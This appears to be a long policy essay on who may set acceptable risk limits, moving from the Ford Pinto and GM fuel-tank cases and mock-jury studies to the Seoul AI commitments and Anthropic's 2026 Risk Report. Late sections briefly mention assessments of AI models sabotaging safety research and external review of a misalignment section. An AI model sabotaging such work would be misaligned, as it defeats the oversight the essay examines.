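Whoever sets the limit needs authority from the people at risk. Estimating the risk takes detailed knowledge of the product, which the maker usually has. A verifier needs enough of that knowledge to spot a bad assumption, access to the maker's internal tests, and an employer that does not profit from approval. The maker's knowledge is therefore a reason to let it estimate the risk, but not to let it set the limit or verify its own work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for an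 AI regulator modelled on aviation's. Such a regulator could set a strict public limit and still miss a dangerous model if it had to rely on the developer's staff to report what the tests found.

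## Ford and General Motors: companies that weighed deaths against costs, and how juries and the public judged them

American carmakers can sell a new model without a regulator's approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards, and each maker certifies that its own cars meet them and decides how far to exceed them. When Ford brought out the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in 1970, no federal standard yet limited fuel leaks after a rear-end crash, so Ford alone decided how much fire risk the people inside would bear.

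### The Pinto and the repairs Ford postponed

In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The impact pushed the fuel tank into the axle housing, which punctured the tank, and the car filled with flames. Gray died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with disfiguring burns.

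Ford had known about the weakness, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). The company wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The car's styling put the tank behind the rear axle, leaving only 9 or 10 inches of crush space to absorb an impact. In Ford's tests, the tank leaked at 21 miles per hour. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have added a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle housing, a better bumper and more crush space, which together would have kept the tank safe in a collision like Gray's.

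In April 1971 Ford managers discussed a report that recommended waiting until 1976 to add a shield or lining to the fuel tanks of several models. The delay would save $10.9 million. Ford built Gray's car six months after that meeting. This account leans towards the plaintiffs because an appeal court reads disputed evidence in favour of the side that won at trial, but the test results and the 1971 report came from Ford.

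The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, or about 0.05 percent of Ford's net worth. Ford and Grimshaw both appealed, and the higher court upheld the reduced award. It reasoned that without punitive damages, a manufacturer might find it cheaper to pay compensation than to repair a defect, especially since federal fines for a related series of violations were capped at $800,000.

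The court also held that Ford had put off the repairs by "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". But the passage it reprinted from the 1971 report contains only engineering costs and no estimate of deaths. Ford staff estimated deaths in another document, which became far more famous.

### The memo, line by line

*Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires* (1973), by Ford employees Grush and Saunby, compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks when cars roll over with the value of the harm prevented. Mother Jones reproduced their figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

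| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars modified | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks modified | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
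| **Total cost** | | | **$137.5 million** |

The cost was 2.8 times the benefit, so the memo was an argument against the change. The $200,000 was the rounded total of the losses from a death, mostly the victim's future earnings. The Australian business school AGSM reproduces part of the breakdown, which includes $10,000 for pain and suffering and $900 for the funeral.

With the other figures unchanged, the result would have reversed at any value of life above about $690,000:

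($137.5 million − $12.1 million − $1.5 million) ÷ 180 = $688,000.

Regulators now use much higher values, because they base them on what people will pay to avoid a small risk instead of what a dead person would have earned. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives the example of workers who each accept $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the job. For every 10,000 such workers, total compensation would be $9.1 million and one death would be expected, so the value of a statistical life is $9.1 million. The US Department of Transportation was using that figure when Viscusi wrote. That is about $1.7 million in 1973 prices, so 180 lives would be worth about $310 million, more than twice the cost of the change. An analyst who used this method and kept all of Ford's other figures would have recommended the change.

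### What the memo did not decide

In the popular version of the story, Ford left an $11 part out of the Pinto because it calculated that paying for burned customers would be cheaper. The AGSM page gives this version, stating under the same table, "On this analysis, Ford decided not to modify the Pinto."

Gary Schwartz, a UCLA law professor, corrected this account in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). The memo dealt with rollovers in new vehicles from every American maker, whereas the Pinto's notorious weakness was in rear-end crashes. Ford prepared the memo for NHTSA to oppose a proposed standard, and took the $200,000 value of a life from NHTSA's own published estimate. That figure represented the loss to society from a death, not what Ford expected to pay in court.

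The memo's contents and date support Schwartz's account. Its heading refers to the "static rollover test". It covers 12.5 million vehicles, about nine times the 1.4 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats that Ford agreed to recall in 1978. Grush and Saunby wrote it after Ford had built and sold Gray's car and after Gray had died.

Schwartz also disputed the Pinto's reputation as an unusually deadly car. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the article that made the case famous, put the number of burn deaths at 500 "by conservative estimates". The following year, federal investigators counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) collects the comparisons from Schwartz's article. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire for every million Pintos, against 7.3 for small cars and 6.8 for all vehicles. In 1975 the Pinto's overall death rate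 was 8.7 percent below the average for cars of its size. But an analysis of 1975 to 1980 found that the Pinto's rate of fatal fires after rear-end crashes was 2.74, against 2.24 for comparable cars. The Pinto was therefore about as safe as its rivals overall and somewhat worse in the kind of crash that killed Gray.

These corrections clear Ford of the calculation in the legend, but Ford still sold a car whose tank it knew was weak and postponed cheap repairs. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three young women in another Pinto. Danley points out that the trial concerned how Ford had handled the recall, not whether the design was acceptable.

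### General Motors and the Ivey memo

General Motors (GM) had its own memo, written in 1973 by an engineer named Edward Ivey. According to Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents injured people, Ivey assumed up to 500 deaths a year in fuel-fed fires and valued each at $200,000. That came to about $2.40 for each of the roughly 41 million GM cars then on the road. Protecting the fuel tank would cost about $8.59 a car, so GM would save $6.19 a car by leaving the design alone.

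On these figures, the comparison is faulty even by its own logic. The $2.40 is a yearly cost, based on one year's deaths, while GM would pay the $8.59 only once per car. Over ten years on the road, a car would account for about $24 in deaths, nearly three times the price of protecting its fuel tank. Grush and Saunby avoided this mistake by comparing a year's deaths with the cost of modifying a year's new vehicles.

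In 1999, a Los Angeles jury in *Anderson v. General Motors* ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. It was the largest punitive award in any personal injury case up to that time. Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, attributes its size partly to the fact that GM had compared fire risks with design costs. The punitive damages were later reduced to about $1 billion.

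Chrysler faced a similar case over the death of Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old who was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened in a 1994 crash. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, but an appeals court later overturned the award. Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child, when they should compare the cost of changing every vehicle with the number of deaths the change would prevent. Even that comparison might not have helped Chrysler, because at $9.1 million a life, the latch would have been worth fitting to 18 million minivans to save one person. Chrysler's better defence was its claim that the old latch posed no significant risk.

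### Do jurors punish the analysis itself?

Real verdicts cannot show whether a company's risk analysis increased its punishment, because nobody can rerun the trial without the analysis. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) therefore gave car accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. In some versions the company had analysed the risk and concluded that a safety improvement was not worth its cost, and in others it had not analysed the risk. The analyses also differed in method, including the value the company put on a life.

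The mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done an analysis. Even a sound analysis, of the kind that government agencies use, did not protect the company. Companies that placed a higher value on life received larger penalties, although a higher value should lead them to choose safer designs. Viscusi attributes the larger penalties to anchoring, the tendency to make estimates close to a number one has just seen. A company that values a life at several million dollars gives jurors a high starting point for the penalty.

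In Viscusi's experiments, reported in *Punitive Damages* (2002), mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost, though the size of the award depended on how the trial presented the analysis. Viscusi also gave jurors instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards, but they would not or could not follow them.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the findings of the 2000 experiment but questioned Viscusi's explanation that they reflected hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that one would have foreseen it. MacCoun replied that all the participants knew how the accident had turned out, so hindsight could not explain why they treated the versions differently. They might instead hold a view of blame that conflicts with cost-benefit analysis. He also noted that such experiments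 can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials, where jurors deliberate. Even MacCoun repeated the legend that Ford had rejected an $11 change to the Pinto because of the memo.

### The price of a life, and who sets it

One explanation for the penalties is that people object to putting any price on a life, so they irrationally punish companies for the kind of thinking that makes products safer. Another is that people object to a company setting that price when it keeps the savings and others bear the danger.

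Regulators provide a partial test, because they make the same calculation. The $200,000 per death in Ford's memo came from NHTSA. The Department of Transportation has since used a value of life to decide on rules for tyre-pressure monitors, roof strength and truck drivers' hours. When the department proposed a tougher test for leaks in rear-end crashes, it put the cost at $35 million a year and counted 57 deaths a year in such crashes. Even if the rule prevented all of those deaths, it would cost about $614,000 per life saved. A more lenient regulator could have declined to require that much spending, as Ford had urged in 1973.

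The regulator's estimates are not always better than a company's. In 1983 NHTSA estimated that its fuel-system standard prevented 400 deaths a year, but in 1990 it found that the standard had not affected deaths. Neither estimate caused anything like the anger over the Pinto, which suggests that the arithmetic alone was not what offended people about Ford.

But regulators and companies also differ in ways unrelated to profit. An agency publishes its analysis and invites comments before anyone is hurt, when nobody can say which people will die. A jury reads a company's internal memo after the harm is done, with a burned child in the courtroom. Agencies sometimes cause outrage too. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped a method that valued the lives of people over 70 at about a third less than those of younger adults, after older Americans protested.

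Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that people can disapprove of weighing a life against money even when the person doing so has nothing to gain. Participants read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or use the money for the hospital's other needs. They condemned a director who refused the transplant. They also disliked hesitation over whether the child was worth the money, and thought less of a director who approved the transplant after long reflection than of one who approved it quickly. But when the choice was between two dying children, long reflection improved their opinion of the director.

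People are therefore uncomfortable with pricing lives, and this probably explains part of what Viscusi found. The larger penalties for companies that valued life more highly are especially hard to defend as a protest against corporate greed. But Viscusi varied only what the company had done, not who had done the analysis, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would give some mock jurors an identical analysis by a public agency.

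Who may decide how much to spend on safety is a separate question from whether jurors reason well about it. Viscusi defends companies' risk analyses by arguing that informed customers can pay for as much safety as they want, but he concedes that some risks, such as pollution, have no market price and may need government regulation. This defence fits the Pinto poorly, because its buyers had not seen Ford's crash tests and Grimshaw was a passenger. It fits catastrophic AI risk even less well, since most of the people exposed are not parties to any sale. By Viscusi's reasoning, a public authority would have to set the incentives for such a risk.

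### The incentive not to write estimates down

If a careful estimate can increase a company's punishment, its lawyers have reason to prefer that nobody writes one. Viscusi argues that this happened in the American car industry. All the major makers analysed the costs and risks of their designs in detail in the 1970s and 1980s, but he believes they stopped after juries and newspapers vilified them for it.

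GM fitted a faulty ignition switch to several models. The key could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers closed an inquiry into the switch in 2005 because they found no repair that made business sense, and the company did not recall the cars until 2014. By then it had documented 13 deaths. The 315-page report that GM commissioned afterwards mentions no study of the switch's safety. GM had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Managers also had a gesture called the "GM nod", used in meetings to agree that something should be done without intending to do it.

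GM had still decided that a repair was not worth its cost, but it had not estimated how many people would die, so nobody inside or outside the company had a figure to challenge. Viscusi's explanation for the missing estimate is plausible but hard to prove. Companies also avoid recording known defects because the records help plaintiffs and can trigger recalls, which would be true even if jurors approved of cost-benefit analysis.

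The Department of Transportation fined GM $35 million, the maximum for failing to report the defect, or about $2.7 million for each of the 13 documented deaths. The department valued preventing a death at $9.1 million when it wrote safety rules, and a fine at that rate would have been $118 million. Viscusi proposes raising penalties to at least that level and giving companies legal protection for their risk analyses.

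The two proposals conflict if protection means keeping the analyses out of court. The public learned of Ford's 1971 report and crash tests because Grimshaw's lawyers could put them before a jury. A law could instead require companies to estimate the risk and give the estimate to a regulator, as Congress did for safety-critical information about aircraft after the 737 MAX crashes. A company that didn't submit an estimate would then be breaking the law, so it would no longer be safer not to make one.

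AI developers face the same incentive. A developer that writes down a probability of catastrophe and then releases its model has created valuable evidence for plaintiffs. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 rely partly on warnings by the companies' own leaders. A capability threshold is less legally risky because it need not mention deaths.

Speaking openly about deaths can also hurt a company outside the courtroom. At a TechCrunch conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot. Mawakana thought it would, and added that the challenge was making sure society held companies to a high enough safety standard. Critical headlines presented the answer as Waymo's announcement that the public was ready for its cars to kill someone. They tended to omit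 the second half of the answer, where Mawakana treated the safety standard as something for society to set.

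## The Seoul commitments of 2024: governments ask developers to set the limits

Ford chose how much fire risk its customers would bear because no federal standard yet covered it. AI developers were in a similar position with catastrophic risk in May 2024, when governments asked them to write down their own limits. Britain and South Korea were hosting the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings on AI safety, and on May 21 they announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

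The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, joined later. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties.

### What the companies promised

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". A company could base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, on estimates of risk or on the safeguards in place, as long as it was possible to check whether a model had crossed them. Each company also undertook "not to develop or deploy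 a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

Companies were to define these thresholds with input from "trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". Each company could therefore decide whom to trust and when a government's input was appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. If someone used an American company's model to start a pandemic, people in Kenya could die, but the only government the commitments mention as a source of input on that model's limits is the American one.

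The companies also promised to explain how they had decided on their thresholds. They agreed to state "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public took part in assessing the risks and the framework, so a company that had consulted nobody could keep that promise by saying so.

### What the ministers kept for themselves

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China attended the summit but did not sign. The ministers acknowledged that governments had a role, alongside companies, academics and civil society, in identifying the thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. They also reaffirmed "the particular responsibility of developers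 for the safety of these systems".

The companies' text concerns intolerable risks, while the ministers' text concerns severe ones. In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described this as a division of labour in which companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would work together to "set thresholds where risks become severe".

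Suppose governments agree that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon poses a severe risk. Someone must still decide whether to release such a model if its safeguards leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack. According to Donelan, the company makes that decision. In nuclear power and aviation, regulators set the limit on risk.

### The proposals due before Paris

Governments made little visible progress on their share of the work. In 2024, the OECD held a *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asking how governments or companies could set thresholds and what should happen when a system exceeds one. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report on this consultation and on a survey of 166 experts about 98 statements. They write that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and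 how to set them.

Three days before the Paris summit opened, a panel was due to discuss whether thresholds would be useful at all, according to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*. The Washington think tank CSIS explains in *France’s AI Action Summit* that the summit itself turned from safety towards AI adoption. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the programme had no place for the companies to report on the frameworks they had promised.

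By July 2026 there was still no common minimum. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much expected harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

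Anterola and colleagues propose converting such thresholds into one unit, the expected harm that AI adds each year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same figure calculated without AI. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed and each success costs $2 million, for an expected harm of $100 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 6 percent, the expected harm rises to $144 million, of which AI added $44 million.

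A public authority could set a limit in this unit and apply it to every developer. But the method would not determine how much added harm to allow, and Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

### What the companies wrote

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, but six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not. Two others published something different: IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung described safety for AI that runs on its devices, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

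Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0 percent means the framework does not mention a practice, and 100 percent means it meets the highest standard. One or two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two more reviewed them. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

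Three of the criteria bear directly on who decides what risk is acceptable, and how.

| Company | Defining a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators about it | Justifying departures from other industries' norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 8% | 0% | 0% |
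| G42 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The first column averages each company's scores for describing an intolerable outcome in words, assigning it a probability, and quantifying both its probability and its severity. Meta earned 75 percent on the first by naming outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. It earned 10 percent on the second and, like every other company, zero on the third, for an average of 28 percent.

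Some companies put numbers on the severity of harm. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's figures are more than ten times higher for casualties and more than a hundred times higher for damage. Neither company states what chance of such harm it would accept, whereas Britain's guideline for major industrial sites gives both a number of deaths and a maximum frequency.

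The second column measures whether a framework sets out a structured way to seek the public's views on the risk tolerance, or specifies when the company must consult a regulator. Google DeepMind's score of 10 percent overstates how far it did either, because the company earned it by drawing on "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums to set its capability thresholds, rather than on the views of the public or a regulator.

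Every entry in the last column is zero. A company that accepted more risk than a nuclear regulator allows could have earned credit there by showing that the benefits justify the extra risk. But without a stated probability, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has exceeded the nuclear limit.

Governments appear in the frameworks mostly as recipients of information. G42, an Emirati company, promises its government more detailed information than it gives others. Anthropic promised to notify a US agency if a model needed more than the company's basic protections. Both companies scored 90 percent for sharing information with governments and other developers. But the government learns about a model only after the company has chosen the threshold, so these promises give governments no say in the level of risk.

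These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. They scored only documents, so a company that consulted officials privately would still get zero. But the companies had promised at Seoul to explain how they chose their thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues found no framework that documents a process for setting the risk tolerance behind those thresholds.

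Stelling and colleagues also concede that risk analysis for AI may need methods that don't exist yet. That could excuse the lack of a probability, but it is a weaker excuse for not consulting anyone. The American and British nuclear regulators invited public comment on their limits while their risk estimates were still rough.

Later assessments show little sign of change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still treats public input into companies' criteria for accepting risk as a proposal from other researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed evidence up to June 3 for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The index credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,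 Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, but finds that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

### Did governments delegate the decision?

A developer could argue that governments delegated the decision to developers at Seoul, and with it some of their own authority. The British and Korean governments, both elected, had publicly asked developers to say which risks were intolerable. The UK Government said in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the two governments had "secured commitment" from the companies. Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, said the companies had established the commitments "in collaboration with" the two governments.

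On the other reading, governments merely recorded a power the companies already held. Anthropic and OpenAI had each adopted a framework in 2023, and no company needed permission to release a model before or after Seoul. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union only noted the commitments.

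The second reading fits the facts better. A government can delegate only a power it has. The FAA could delegate certification to Boeing's staff because the law made certification the FAA's job. The governments at Seoul had no such power to delegate. Only two of the 16 companies, Naver and Samsung, were headquartered in a host country, although Google's DeepMind unit is based in London. The governments also could not have approved the companies' limits, because most of the frameworks did not yet exist. British ministers, by contrast, had reports on Canvey Island when they ruled on it.

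Still, the governments encouraged developers to act before any law required it, which is a fair argument for having the companies set some limits. Several supporters expected the arrangement to be temporary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, wrote that the commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, called them a foundation for national regulation.

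Some legislatures have since given the frameworks legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer violates its own framework. This comes closer to delegation, since a legislature has made the company's promises enforceable. But the company still writes the framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

### The five tests

The people exposed to the risk did not authorise the companies' limits. Their representatives authorised them only in a weak sense, by asking companies to set some limits. Ministers had the standing to go further, at least for their own citizens, but they chose to work on which risks are severe and let developers decide whether to tolerate them.

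Developers know their models better than any ministry does, and the ministers acknowledged a need for more science and data. But developers' frameworks give little evidence that they can estimate the risk they are accepting. Even a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75 percent for governance.

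Developers also profit from a looser limit, and they can change the limit themselves. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capabilities. The final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues do not show that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but the Seoul arrangement would not have prevented it from doing so.

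The companies had promised at Seoul to explain publicly any changes to their approach. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened commitments without clear justification. Google DeepMind's earlier framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version dropped that figure and newly allowed the company to consider how little a model would add to the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic, by contrast, published extensive reasons in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

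Outsiders have few ways to contest these decisions. Home governments may offer input but gained no veto, and a company's executives usually have final authority. Outside evaluators who disagree with a developer could tell the public, but none of the 12 frameworks commits the company to letting evaluators report their findings without interference.

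## Anthropic and OpenAI: how two developers decide what risk is justified

Anthropic and OpenAI both had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and both now describe in some detail who inside the company may accept a catastrophic risk and on what grounds. They also allow for the possibility that competitors will be less careful.

### From a ceiling on risk to a weighing of risk and benefit

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

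Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report includes a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, without specifying a number of deaths.

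Setting a ceiling on risk and weighing risk against benefit can lead to different decisions. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and a new model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance but would speed up cancer research. Under the ceiling, the company must make the model safer or hold it back, however valuable the research. Under the weighing, it may release the model if it decides the research is worth the danger. British nuclear regulators use both methods, but allow the weighing only below their upper limit. Anthropic's old policy had a ceiling, though a vague one because the company never put a number on "acceptable", and its new policy has no ceiling.

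A footnote to the old promise let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. Before the rewrite, they say, Anthropic's default was strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Its default is now weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

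For each of four capability thresholds, Anthropic lists what it will do alone and what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". One threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic promises filters and security for these models at least as strong as its current ones. It recommends that the industry adopt stronger protections that even well-funded attackers would probably fail to defeat. Anthropic will not commit to following these recommendations alone, so it may release a model without the protections it believes are needed for safety.

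### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report then goes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

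The procedure changes when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The policy does not name anyone to judge whether the role was major, but it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for interpreting the rules. The officer could therefore decide whether their own decision needs further approval.

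The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, and under the arrangement it announced in 2023, trustees choose their own successors. No government or electorate takes part in the choice. The Trust's power is also limited. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The board can also change the Responsible Scaling Policy after only consulting the Trust.

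Anthropic's policy gives no outsider the power to stop a release. The Trust can ask for an external review, and Anthropic must commission one when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Reviewers may criticise the company in public as long as they keep its secrets. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days but does not yet promise to wait for them before the board and the Trust consider the report.

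The reports' timing also makes them a weaker check on releases. A Risk Report covers models already in use on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic publishes separate safety documents when it releases models, but it may not publish its full argument that the benefits justify the risks until the public has been exposed to those risks for months. An airline, by contrast, cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it.

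### The August 2026 report

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on its models as of July 15. The report rated no risk above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for cybersecurity readers. The risk that a widely trusted model would sabotage important work, such as safety research, rose from "very low" to "low". The risk from automated AI research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in that rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

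Anthropic also disclosed a mistake that had affected an earlier risk rating. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with some contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people took part in those conversations. Although Anthropic knows its own models best, it published the rating in February 2026 without knowing that one of its main safeguards was off for these conversations.

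The ratings are words, but for new biological weapons Anthropic also gave numbers, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out. Anthropic put the chance that any one capable group would try to make such a weapon at 1 to 10 percent. It gave each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing something much worse than Covid-19, and a finished weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance of being used within a decade. At the top of each range, the chance for one group is

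0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

Anthropic's highest estimate of the total risk was 1 in 50 per decade, equal to the risk from ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks even this estimate is too low.

A 1 in 50 chance per decade of a disaster worse than Covid-19 is about 1 in 500 a year. If Anthropic's models raised that risk by a tenth, they would add a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000. Britain's guideline for major industrial sites treats an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if its yearly chance is higher than 1 in 5,000. The guideline does not apply to pandemics, and nobody has measured how much Anthropic's models add to the risk. But a risk that Anthropic calls "low" could be far larger than a safety regulator would allow.

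Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. The benefits it listed include its delay in releasing a powerful model called Mythos Preview, its support for some safety laws, its alignment research and its openness about its own mistakes. It also acknowledged that it speeds up AI development elsewhere, because competitors copy its models' outputs, its research spreads and its success attracts investment. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the case but writes of the company, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this."

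Many of the benefits Anthropic lists consist of it behaving better than another company might in its position. These count as benefits only if another company would otherwise take its place. A patient cured by a new drug, however, is better off whichever company leads the industry. Anthropic also lists socially useful applications, but its case depends heavily on what its competitors would do.

The ratings also cover a much shorter period than the warnings from Anthropic's own staff. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction is for the next decade, whereas the report assesses existing models, including how they might corrupt later ones. Both could be right, but Anthropic could then approve one low-risk model after another on the way to a model that carries most of the danger.

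### What outside reviewers could tell the public

Mowshowitz noted that the Trust did not request an external review of the August report. Reviewers from METR examined two sections anyway. Three of them, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote about sabotage by AI models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight because they saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither.

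METR had much more access when it studied automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is twice the normal pace of progress.

Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version of its report, where it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

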